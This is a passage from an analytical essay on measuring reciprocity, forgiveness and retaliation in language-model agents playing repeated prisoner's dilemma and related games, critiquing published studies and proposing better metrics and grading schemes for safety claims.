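With this weighting, Claude Sonnet 4 has exactly the rates of G, the generous agent, and GPT-4o has those of V. The match depends on the weighting because both models also respond to their own last move. The two models differ only after a round in which they themselves defected, but this difference affects how they score after a mistake. If one of two copies of GPT-4o defected by mistake, both would defect from then on and earn 1 point a round. After the same mistake, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would take turns defecting and average 2.5 points.

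Pal and colleagues also entered the models' strategies in 15 tournaments, each based on a different version of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 came first in 12 of them when strategies also played copies of themselves and in 11 when they didn't. GPT-4o never came first.

Games between these models do not reveal the difference. In ten-round games, every model cooperated in every round when the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds. When the prompt said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the others still cooperated throughout. No model had a chance to respond to a defection, so the transcripts contain no evidence about $q$.

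Small changes to the prompt had large effects that the gap index would miss. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Be a saint", four of the five models, all except Llama, cooperated after every outcome. When they added "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" instead, the same four defected after every outcome, yet the gap index is zero in both cases.

Smaller changes in the two rates could also leave the index almost unchanged. Telling Llama that the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round lowered its rates from 99% and 41% to 50% and 0%, but lowered its gap index only from 0.58 to 0.50. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperating from 1 point to 7 while keeping the benefit to the partner at 10. GPT-5's rates fell from 82% and 49% to 56% and 22%, but its index only moved from 0.33 to 0.34. At the costs in between, the index varied between 0.27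 and 0.42.

Affonso also tested Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after defection. Affonso calls it an "anti-reciprocator" for this reason, whereas Pal and colleagues compare it to generous tit-for-tat. They may disagree because Affonso pooled different games, showed the model the full history, announced the last round and used a setting that made responses more random. Neither study isolates which of these mattered, but an evaluator shouldn't treat a response rate as a fixed property of the model.

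### Niceness and provocability

Measuring separate traits also avoids relying on one score. Axelrod called a strategy nice if it is never the first to defect, and provocable if it retaliates when the other player defects. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani had language models play against 240 classical strategies and concluded that the models were nice, provocable and generous.

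Their evidence for this is thin. They define niceness as how often a player cooperates in the first round, forgiveness as how often it cooperates after a defection, and retaliation as how often it defects after one. They report these scores only for classical strategies and don't name the language models they tested. By their definitions, if forgiveness is $q$, retaliation is $1-q$, so the two scores give the same information. Their table doesn't always follow these definitions, since it gives always-cooperate 0% for forgiveness, the same as always-defect.

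Singh and colleagues also compared a model with ten people when an opponent changed strategy partway through a game. The model took an average of 3.7 rounds to adapt, compared with 5.4 for the people. They conclude that people cooperated more in the long run, but they report cooperation rates of 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, they report that the model cooperated in 81.4% of rounds and scored 4.25 points. If that score is an average per round, it is impossible with Axelrod's payoffs, which would allow at most about 3.4 at that cooperation rate.

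We can get better figures for both traits from Affonso's data. In the next table, niceness is the share of games that a model opened with C, and provocability is $1-q$.

| Model | Opened with cooperation | Defected after a defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 93.9% |
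| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 99.0% |

The opening moves separate the models well, but they measure niceness incompletely because a player can open with C and still be the first to defect later. The provocability column is much less useful. GPT-5 Nano looks more provocable than Opus 4.6, but it also defected after 97.9% of its partner's cooperative moves, so a partner's defection hardly changed its behaviour. Measuring retaliation by $1-q$ alone cannot distinguish a model that responds to mistreatment from one that defects anyway.

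An earlier study shows why niceness and retaliation are still worth measuring separately. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 failed to retaliate even against opponents who cooperated less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 behaved much like grim trigger. A model can therefore be nice but fail to retaliate when provoked, and an evaluator who measured only its opening moves would miss this.

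### Two difference scores in SODE

A better measure of provocability compares how a model behaves after a betrayal with how it behaves after mutual cooperation. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) includes such a measure in its framework for evaluating the social behaviour of language models. Its "conditional cooperation drop" is the model's rate of cooperation after both players cooperated, minus its rate after it cooperated and the partner defected. The model had cooperated in both cases, so a difference can't come from its own last move.

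Their other measure, "regime discrimination", is the model's rate of cooperation with generous opponents minus its rate with extortionate ones. The opponents were four programs, two generous and two extortionate, and each played 50 games of 30 rounds. Jung and colleagues tested five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They call two of these instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow instructions. The other three are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

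| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Both measures are differences, so neither gives the level of cooperation. Jung and colleagues note that a low regime score, such as Olmo's 0.02 or Gemma's 0.07, can mean either indiscriminate cooperation or universal defection. To argue that the instruction-tuned models were too compliant, the researchers also had to look at payoffs, where extortionate opponents often earned more than these models did.

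The problem also affects scores further from zero. The published probabilities for the four opponents let us calculate how often G and V would cooperate in the long run. G would cooperate in every round with the generous opponents and in 79% of rounds with the extortionate ones, for a regime score of 0.21. V would cooperate in 17% of rounds with the generous opponents and in none with the extortionate ones, for a score of 0.17. Both would have a cooperation drop of 0.5. The SODE scores would make the two agents look nearly the same, although V would cooperate less often with generous opponents than G would with extortionate ones.

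Jung and colleagues then reminded two of the models that the best move for one round may not give the highest total over the whole game. Qwen's regime score rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while its cooperation drop barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.91. The separate cooperation rates show that the score rose because Qwen cooperated more steadily with generous opponents. Its cooperation with extortionate ones collapsed with or without the reminder. An evaluator who saw only the higher score couldn't have ruled out that Qwen had instead become harsher towards extortioners.

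The reminder had little effect on Llama, whose scores moved from −0.12 and −0.28 to −0.10 and −0.18. One summary table in the paper compares each model's result after the reminder with its whole group's average before it, so the table doesn't show how much each model changed. The regime score for reasoning models appears to rise there from 0.29 to 0.80, but Qwen started at 0.53.

SODE also comes close to measuring a neutral baseline in its single-round games, where Jung and colleagues showed models a stranger's reputation, based on how the stranger had treated others. The reasoning models cooperated with high-reputation strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-reputation ones, and the instruction-tuned models did so 37 points more often. When the prompt gave no information about the stranger, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20%.

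These baselines limit how much of each gap can come from rewarding a good reputation or penalising a bad one. From a baseline of 60%, a good reputation can raise the reasoning models' cooperation by at most 40 points, so at least 13 points of their 53-point gap must come from helping low-reputation strangers less. From a baseline of 20%, a bad reputation can lower the instruction-tuned models' cooperation by at most 20 points, so at least 17 points of their 37-point gap must come from helping high-reputation strangers more. Both limits are uncertain because the trial set had only ten trials without reputation information, compared with 1,000 with it. The reputations also describe how strangers treated others, not how they treated the model. Still, more neutral trials would be easy to add and would show whether a model mainly rewards or penalises.

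### How long the numbers last

Newer versions have replaced the models tested in these studies, and the older models' rates are a poor guide to those of their successors. Even within Affonso's sample, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The two response rates didn't always change in the same direction either. Across Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, the gap index rose from 0.064 to 0.429 to 0.833, and cooperation after cooperation rose from 12.5% to 54.0% to 83.6%. Forgiveness rose from 6.1% to 11.1% and then fell to 0.3%, so a reader couldn't have predicted from the first two versions that the third would almost never forgive.

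## What the two rates leave out

Even for one version of one model, $p$ and $q$ average over what the agent itself did in the round before, everything the partner did earlier, and the details of the evaluator's prompt. This is harmless for a reactive agent, which responds only to the partner's last move. Language models also respond to these other factors, so one model can produce very different pairs of rates, and two models with the same pair can behave differently.

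### The agent's own last move

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play 10,000 games of ten rounds, each model always against a copy of itself. They work with four cooperation rates instead of two. Let $p_{XY}$ be the probability that the agent cooperates after a round in which it played X and its partner played Y, so $p_{CD}$ is its rate after it cooperated and the partner defected. We can rewrite the four rates as a base level, which is simply their average, and three contrasts:

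$$\text{reciprocity: } R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{CC} + p_{DC}) - (p_{CD} + p_{DD})\big]$$

$$\text{persistence: } S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{CC} + p_{CD}) - (p_{DC} + p_{DD})\big]$$

$$\text{matching: } M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{CC} + p_{DD}) - (p_{CD} + p_{DC})\big]$$

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move on the agent's next move, and persistence is the effect of the agent's own last move. Matching is the tendency to cooperate after rounds in which both players made the same move. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1, and its persistence and matching are both 0. An agent that always repeats its own last move has a persistence of 1, and win-stay-lose-shift has a matching of 1.

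Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which matched G and V in the study by Pal and colleagues, show why persistence matters. Both have reciprocity and matching scores of 0.5, but persistence is −0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.5 for GPT-4o. After defecting, Claude Sonnet 4 always went back to cooperating, while GPT-4o always defected again.

An evaluator might try to measure reciprocity from only the rounds in which the players disagreed, by calculating $p_{CD} - p_{DC}$. A reciprocal player should cooperate less after being exploited than after exploiting its partner, so a negative difference looks like reciprocity and a positive one looks like its opposite. Han and colleagues warn that this is a mistake, and the algebra is short:

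$$S - R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{CC} + p_{CD} - p_{DC} - p_{DD}) - (p_{CC} + p_{DC} - p_{CD} - p_{DD})\big] = p_{CD} - p_{DC}$$

A positive difference therefore means only that the agent's own last move affects it more than its partner's last move does. The mistake would have changed the conclusion about most of their models.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching | $p_{CD} - p_{DC}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
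| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.09 | 0.84 |

All five differences are positive, which would make every model look anti-reciprocal. Only Qwen actually cooperated less after its partner had cooperated.

The gap index can go wrong in the other direction. Let $w_C$ be how often the agent had itself cooperated in the rounds where its partner cooperated, and $w_D$ how often it had done so in the rounds where its partner defected. Working out $p$ and $q$ from the four rates gives

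$$p - q = R + S\,(w_C - w_D) + M\,(w_C + w_D - 1)$$

The index equals reciprocity if both weights are one half. But players in a repeated game often end up making the same moves, so $w_C$ tends to be higher than $w_D$, and persistence then adds to the index. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Grok's contrasts would give an index of 0.60, three times its reciprocity. Qwen's would give 0.35, which would make it look moderately reciprocal even though it responds slightly negatively to kindness.

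### What persistence may really measure

Han and colleagues conclude that the models condition more on their own past moves than on their partners'. That may be true, but part of the persistence probably comes from the design. Each agent's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish, and they estimate the contrasts from cells that combine both personas. Qwen cooperated 7% of the time under the cooperative persona and 80% under the selfish one, the reverse of what the personas describe, for reasons discussed below.

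Suppose an agent ignored the history of the game and cooperated at those two rates, depending on its persona. If it has just cooperated, it probably has the persona that cooperates 80% of the time, so it will probably cooperate again. Averaged over both personas, it would cooperate in about 74% of rounds after its own cooperation and 20% after its own defection. This agent would have a persistence of 0.54 without any memory, compared with Qwen's measured 0.75. The same calculation gives about 0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose persona made much less difference. This problem affects reciprocity less, because the partner's persona was assigned independently of the agent's own.

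Averaging also hides how cooperation varies between games. Claude and Qwen cooperated about equally often, in 41.5% and 43.5% of rounds. But in 60% of its games, Qwen cooperated in every round or in none, compared with 9% for Claude. A user whose agent dealt with Qwen would usually get either a very good partner or a very bad one.

More measures don't help if the evaluator reports the wrong ones. Han and colleagues plot the models by reciprocity and persistence, which are both zero for always-cooperate, always-defect and win-stay-lose-shift. G and V also share a point, with reciprocity 0.5 and persistence 0, because swapping the labels C and D changes neither contrast. Plotting $p$ against $q$ would separate always-cooperate from always-defect and G from V, but with equal weights it would not separate win-stay-lose-shift from a player who tosses a coin. An evaluator needs the base level and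 all three contrasts to distinguish all of these players, and even those four numbers describe a player completely only if it remembers a single round.

### Who supplied the defections

The partner's earlier behaviour matters too. Suppose an agent always returns cooperation, forgives a partner's first defection 80% of the time, and never forgives a later one. It plays ten-round games with some partners who defect only once, in the middle of the game, and others who always defect. In each game, the agent has one defection to respond to with the first kind of partner and nine with the second.

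| | Even pool | Friendly pool |
|---|---|---|
| Partners who slip once | 10 | 19 |
| Partners who always defect | 10 | 1 |
| Responses after a defection | 100 | 28 |
| Expected number forgiven | 16 | 16 |
| $q$ | 16% | 57% |
| Gap index | 0.84 | 0.43 |

The agent follows the same rule in both pools. Its $q$ is low in the even pool because always-defectors make up half of the partners but account for 90 of the 100 responses used to measure forgiveness.

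The agent forgives four out of five first offences, though the 16% alone might make it look vindictive. What it does afterwards is hard to fault, since helping an always-defector loses it points and gets nothing back. An agent that wanted to hurt its partner would make the same moves as one that had learned not to waste its help. The mix of partners will affect any agent that uses the longer history, which language models usually have in their prompts, but it doesn't affect a reactive agent in this way. Affonso's test pool, for example, included always-defect.

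In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) formed groups of four from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, and had each group play ten rounds of a public goods game. In a single round, GPT-4o had contributed in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20. Contributions stayed high in groups made up entirely of GPT-4o. In groups that included o1, GPT-4o's contributions fell over the ten rounds, and they fell faster when there were more o1 agents. A rate pooled over these groups would depend on how many groups of each composition the experimenters ran. The decline could be retaliation, self-protection or imitation, and the design cannot distinguish between them.

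### Strangers as a baseline

Even if $p$ and $q$ were free of these problems, telling reward from retaliation would still require the neutral baseline $b$. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring $b$ than most work on language models. Surprisingly, models in that study cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

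This finding comes from the two conditions that Tewolde and colleagues call reputation games. In both, the models met a new partner every round and saw a record of that partner's last three rounds. One condition also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, in a prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. Their claim is about the models collectively, and it may not hold for each model in each game or for games with a fixed partner.

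Taken at face value, the result means that $b$ is higher than $p$. The reward component, $p - b$, is then negative, and the retaliation component is larger than the gap between $p$ and $q$. This is consistent with how the models treated partners who had defected in the previous round, against whom they defected 80% to 100% of the time.

But the partners without a history all appeared in round 1, so the comparison is also between the first round and later ones. Cooperation may have declined as the game went on. The models may also have cooperated at the start to build a good reputation, and the same objection applies to using a player's opening move as a baseline. A partner who had just cooperated might also have defected in the two rounds before that, and the model could see those defections. A partner with no record who joined in round 8 would be a much better test.

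The choice of game changes the answer even more. Tewolde and colleagues also had the models play each dilemma once, again with an unknown partner. All except GPT-4o defected almost every time. If we took $b$ from these games, it would be close to zero for the other five, and nearly all of any gap between $p$ and $q$ in the reputation games would count as reward. If we took it from round 1 of the reputation games, the whole gap would count as retaliation. The partner is unknown in both cases, but in the reputation games cooperating may bring benefits later. A baseline therefore has to come from the same kind of game as the rates it is compared with.

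GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, sorted the reasons for decisions in the models' written reasoning. Uncertainty about the other players' intentions appeared in 58% of the reasoning in reputation games. Reciprocity occasionally appeared when the partner stayed the same, but not when partners changed. These results fit caution better than resentment as a motive, although the stated reasons may not be what produced the decisions.

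### Paying to punish

Li and Shirado also let models pay to punish, not only withhold help. In their second-party punishment game, the model and its partner each start with 100 points and can give 50 to the other, who receives 100. The model reads in the prompt that it gave and its partner didn't. It can pay to remove 30 points from the partner or do nothing. In the third-party version, the model sees one player take points from another and can pay to punish the taker.

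The study tested ten models from five families, half of them reasoning models, with 100 trials of each game. The games lasted one round, but the prompts left open whether more rounds would follow.

| Model | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Punished for itself | Punished for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | 16 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 | 74 | 81 |
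| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 79 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 0 | 57 | 59 |

DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but paid to punish in 79 of 100 trials. GPT-4o nearly always cooperated and rarely punished on its own behalf. Across the ten models, the correlation between cooperating and punishing for oneself is about 0.18, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few models. If DeepSeek-R1 went on defecting in a repeated game, its $p$ and $q$ would both be 0, the same as for an agent that never responds to anyone. The two rates would also miss that some free riders in Nottingham paid to punish low contributors.

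GPT-4o's punishment rates, 13 in the second-party game and 98 in the third-party game, show the risk of replacing $q$ with a single punishment score. An evaluator who ran only the second-party game would rank GPT-4o among the least punitive models, while one who ran only the third-party game would rank it among the most punitive. The third-party game isn't strictly about reciprocity, though, since the model hasn't been harmed.

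In all five families, the reasoning version punished less on its own behalf. It also punished less on behalf of others in three families, but slightly more in DeepSeek and Claude.

These figures also lack a baseline. The models never had the chance to punish a partner who had given, so we don't know how much of the punishment was a response to unkindness. In the games as Li and Shirado describe them, Option A is always the costly choice, whether that means giving or punishing, so a bias toward the first option could have raised some of the rates near 100. That bias can't explain DeepSeek-R1, which chose Option B every time in the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt in the second-party game includes a gift from the model, which DeepSeek-R1 probably would not have made. All ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is better evidence that a model's cooperation and punishment rates can differ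 than of what current models do.

### Units, languages and personas

Han and colleagues presented the prisoner's dilemma to models as a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10, which the models had to minimise. They then multiplied all four penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This should have no effect because it changes the units but not the incentives, like quoting prices in cents instead of dollars.

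The next table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates over the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points more the model cooperated when told "You are cooperative" than when told "You are selfish". "Small penalties" refers to the two scales on which no penalty exceeded 1.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, small penalties | Persona effect, larger penalties |
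|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok went from mostly defecting to almost always cooperating. The average over all five models varied by only 15 percentage points because the models didn't move together, and the curves were negatively correlated for six of the ten pairs. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since Gemini's rates changed by at most 4 points when the researchers repeated four of the scales with it. Number formatting doesn't seem to explain much either, at least for Gemini, since writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation rate by only about 1 point.

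These are overall cooperation rates, and Han and colleagues don't report how $p$ and $q$ changed from scale to scale. The changes in the overall rates could have begun with the opening move. Grok's cooperation in round 1 varied by 76 points over the ten scales, more than its cooperation in later rounds did. If a model tends to repeat its own previous move, a different opening can change the rest of the game even though its responses to its partner stay the same.

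The persona results raise a more basic doubt about whether the moves were scored correctly. With small penalties, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that the interrogation story leaves it unclear whether a "cooperative" prisoner cooperates with the partner in crime or the police. If they are right, some models chose what the researchers scored as defection because they took it to be the helpful move, and every reciprocity measure calculated from those moves would be wrong in the same way.

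Cooperation also varied with the language of the prompt. At the original scale, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86% of the time in English, 55% in French and 50% in Vietnamese. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 44%, 37% and 26%. The Arabic and Chinese results are harder to interpret, because those prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. The effect of scale also depended on language. Between the smallest and the largest scale, Grok's cooperation rose from 14% to 100% in English but only from 39% to 66% in Chinese.

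### Memory and reasoning

Tewolde and colleagues varied how many past rounds the prompt showed. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2, so each act of cooperation adds 1 point to the pair's total. The average payoff is therefore 1 plus the cooperation rate, so we can convert their published payoffs into cooperation rates.

| Condition | 2 rounds shown | 3 rounds shown | 4 rounds shown |
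|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner throughout | 85% | 77% | 85% |
| New partners, partner's record | 49% | 41% | 42% |
| New partners, longer record | 54% | 36% | 41% |

They conclude that history length made little difference with a fixed partner, and that shorter histories went with more cooperation when partners changed. The second conclusion rests mainly on the two-round column, since cooperation was slightly higher with four rounds than with three. They also ran each combination only three times.

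Tewolde and colleagues also found, against their expectations, that models in the reputation games tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely. When models saw only the partner's record, they cooperated 54% of the time with a 70% chance of another round, and 32% with a 90% chance. Part of this difference may be an artefact of how the rounds were weighted. Every game ran for 15 rounds, and each round was weighted by how likely it was to be reached. The first round therefore makes up about 30% of the average in the 70% condition but little more than 10% in the 90% condition. If models cooperate most in round 1, as the result on partners without a history suggests, the average would be higher in the 70% condition even if the models behaved identically in both.

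Asking a model to reason can have a larger effect than any of these changes. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out a fixed number of reasoning steps before deciding whether to contribute to a public good. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered in one step and in 33% when it wrote 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered contributions by 58%.

This may help to explain why GPT-4o's results differ so much between two of these studies. It cooperated in 95% of one-round prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's study, but in only about half of them in the study by Tewolde and colleagues, who asked it to think step by step and to maximise its own points. They also asked it for a probability for each move instead of a choice, then drew the move at random using those probabilities. GPT-4o sometimes identified defecting as the better move but still assigned some probability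 to cooperating, to stay unpredictable. Some of its cooperation therefore came from deliberate randomness, but a rate calculated from its moves would count that cooperation as willingness to help.

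## Reports and scoring rules that keep reward and retaliation apart

No formula applied to an agent's moves can distinguish deliberate randomness from willingness to help, so every report on reciprocity will be incomplete, but some leave out much less than others. An evaluator can compare reports by what is needed to collect them and which agents they tell apart.

| Report | What the evaluator collects | Agents it separates | Agents it still confuses |
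|---|---|---|---|
| Gap index | Responses to cooperation and to defection | Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate | G and V |
| $p$ and $q$, with intervals | The same responses | G and V | A G that rewards and a G that retaliates |
| Reward and retaliation components | Also responses to neutral partners | A G that rewards and a G that retaliates | Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, if no partner ever changes its move |
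| Four conditional rates and the opening move | Responses after each combination of moves, and first moves | Tit-for-tat and grim trigger | An agent that forgives only first offences and one that forgives at random |
| Partner's payoff | Points from games with several partners | An agent that shares the gains and one that keeps most of them | A cautious agent and a spiteful one |
| Costly-punishment test | Choices to pay, with and without provocation | Two constant defectors, only one of which pays to punish | Punishers with different motives |

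Reporting $p$ and $q$ instead of the gap index takes no extra work, because the evaluator already has to calculate both rates to get the index. The other reports need new trials. Some of the four combinations of moves may never arise in ordinary play, so the evaluator may have to describe an invented previous round and ask for the next move.

### A sample report for G and V

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials of each situation and the results match G's and V's true rates exactly. Brackets show 95% intervals. The payoffs are long-run averages for the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. The baseline, the opening moves and the punishment results are invented because G's and V's response rates don't determine them.

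| Figure | G | V |
|---|---|---|
| Gap index | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $p$ | 100% (98 to 100) | 50% (43 to 57) |
| $q$ | 50% (43 to 57) | 0% (0 to 2) |
| Cooperation with neutral partners, $b$ | 50% (40 to 60) | 50% (40 to 60) |
| Reward component, in points | 50 (40 to 60) | 0 (−12 to 12) |
| Retaliation component, in points | 0 (−12 to 12) | 50 (40 to 60) |
| Cooperation after both cooperated | 100% (96 to 100) | 50% (40 to 60) |
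| Cooperation after only the partner defected | 50% (40 to 60) | 0% (0 to 4) |
| Cooperation after only the agent defected | 100% (96 to 100) | 50% (40 to 60) |
| Cooperation after both defected | 50% (40 to 60) | 0% (0 to 4) |
| Opened with cooperation | 100% (96 to 100) | 100% (96 to 100) |
| Payoff of a partner who always cooperates | 2 | 0.5 |
| Payoff of a partner who always defects | 1.5 | 0 |
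| Agent's own payoff against always-defect | −0.5 | 0 |
| Paid to punish a defector | 30% (22 to 40) | 0% (0 to 4) |
| Paid to punish without provocation | 0% (0 to 4) | 0% (0 to 4) |

The only important similarities between the two agents are the first row and the opening move. In this invented case, the "generous" agent is also the only one that pays to hurt anyone, and the evaluator would have found no sign of this in the first eleven rows.

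The two components are less certain than $p$ and $q$ because each also includes the error in $b$, which raises one component and lowers the other.

### Which figures support which safety claims

People usually want a reciprocity test to support a claim about what an agent will do. Each of the four claims below is paired with two agents that have the same gap index, but the claim is much closer to the truth for one agent than for the other.

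| Claim | Figures it needs | Same index, different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will not escalate after an accident | Cooperation after only the partner defected and after only the agent defected; number of defections that follow a single slip | Tit-for-tat and grim trigger |
| Will not exploit a cooperative partner | $p$, with the last round shown separately; payoff of a partner who always cooperates | G and V |
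| Cannot be exploited | Agent's own lowest payoff against partners who try to exploit it | V and G |
| Will not pay to harm | Rate of costly punishment, with and without provocation | Two constant defectors, one of which pays |

When a partner defects once by mistake and then goes back to cooperating, tit-for-tat defects once in reply, while grim trigger defects for the rest of the game. An evaluator who tested both strategies only with partners who always cooperate or always defect would find $p = 1$, $q = 0$ and an index of 1 for each. The strategies differ after a round in which only the partner cooperated, when tit-for-tat always cooperates and grim trigger never does.

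The index is still useful here if the agent is reactive and its partner cooperates steadily after the slip. It then equals the average number of extra defections the slip causes, which is 0.5 for both G and V. But the evaluator first has to establish that the agent is reactive, which requires at least the four conditional rates.

For exploitation of a cooperative partner, $p$ is the obvious figure. Molnar and colleagues have a related measure, which they call asymptotic niceness. Once both players have cooperated in the same round, it is the long-run probability that the partner defects before the agent does:

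$$n = \frac{p\,(1-p')}{1-p\,p'}$$

where $p'$ is the partner's own rate of cooperation after cooperation. Against a partner with $p' = 0.9$, this is 1 for G and about 0.09 for V, so V would nearly always be the one to break the peace. The last round needs its own figure because some models cooperate until their partner can no longer respond, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's games.

"Cannot be exploited" is the hardest claim to support. For a reactive agent in the donation game, the worst possible partner is always-defect. The agent loses $q$ per round to it, so V passes and G doesn't. An agent with a longer memory may have some other weakness, so the evaluator would have to search for an exploiter, perhaps by training one. Even a long search can't prove that none exists. A safer claim is that the agent lost no more than a stated amount to the partners that tried to exploit it.

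The claims can also conflict. An agent that remembers only one round can't tell accidental defections from deliberate ones, so if it forgives some accidents, it must also forgive some deliberate defections. To get full marks on both claims, an agent would need to be able to tell a first offence from a tenth.

The gap index can't support the claim about paying to harm, because it comes from games that never offer the choice.

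Showing that an agent will not do something takes more trials than people tend to expect. If an agent never pays to punish in 10 trials, its true rate of punishing could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it never punishes in 100 trials, the upper limit is about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials.

### Every grade takes a view on retaliation

An evaluator grading agents might naturally give a mark of $p$ for returning kindness and $1-q$ for standing up to defectors, then average the two. But that average is $(1+r)/2$, the gap index rescaled, so G and V tie again at 0.75. If the second mark is instead $q$, for forgiveness, G averages 0.75 and V averages 0.25. The agents' responses are the same in both schemes, and the only change is whether defecting against a defector earns or loses marks.

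All such schemes have the form $p + wq$, where the weight $w$ is how much the evaluator values forgiveness relative to returning kindness.

| Agent | $w=-1$ | $w=-0.5$ | $w=0$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

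The gap index is the column with $w = -1$. For every negative weight, tit-for-tat scores higher than G, and G scores higher than always-cooperate. Every positive weight reverses this order. A weight of zero also takes a moral position, because it treats retaliation as morally irrelevant. Molnar and colleagues began with four intuitions about justice, among them that a just player treats others well, which always-cooperate does perfectly, and that a just player treats others as they treat it, which tit-for-tat does perfectly. All four of their measures correlated negatively with a player's own score, so a good payoff isn't evidence of justice in any of these senses.

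Separate minimums are often better than a weighted sum because they don't let an agent offset exploiting its partners with a high score elsewhere. An evaluator might require $p$ of at least 0.9, $q$ of at least 0.1, and a gap above 1/3 so that partners in this donation game gain by cooperating. G meets all three. V fails on $p$, tit-for-tat on $q$, and always-cooperate on the gap. The minimums still assume that there should be enough retaliation to deter, but not so much that no mistake is ever forgiven. Readers can see that assumption and argue with it.

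An agent whose true rate is close to a minimum can pass or fail by chance. One remedy is to pass an agent only if its whole confidence interval is above the minimum. With 100 responses to cooperation, an agent would then need to cooperate at least 96 times to meet a minimum of 90%, since the interval for 95 starts at 88.8%.

### Moral ratings and moral rewards

Two ratings with odd names show how much can depend on the treatment of bad partners. Singer-Clark (2014), in *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players*, scored strategies under several moral views on the grounds that no single moral code is accepted by everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, his former adviser, explains in *Eigenmorality* how the two of them defined "eigenjesus" and "eigenmoses". Both start from the idea that a moral player cooperates with other moral players. This sounds circular, but it has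 a solution. If $M_{ij}$ is how often player $i$ cooperates with player $j$, each player's rating $v_i$ has to satisfy

$$\lambda v_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest number for which a solution exists. (Google's original method for ranking web pages uses the same trick.) This gives eigenjesus, under which cooperating never lowers a player's rating. Eigenmoses replaces each $M_{ij}$ with $2M_{ij}-1$, so that niceness runs from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. Players can then have negative ratings, and defecting against them earns credit.

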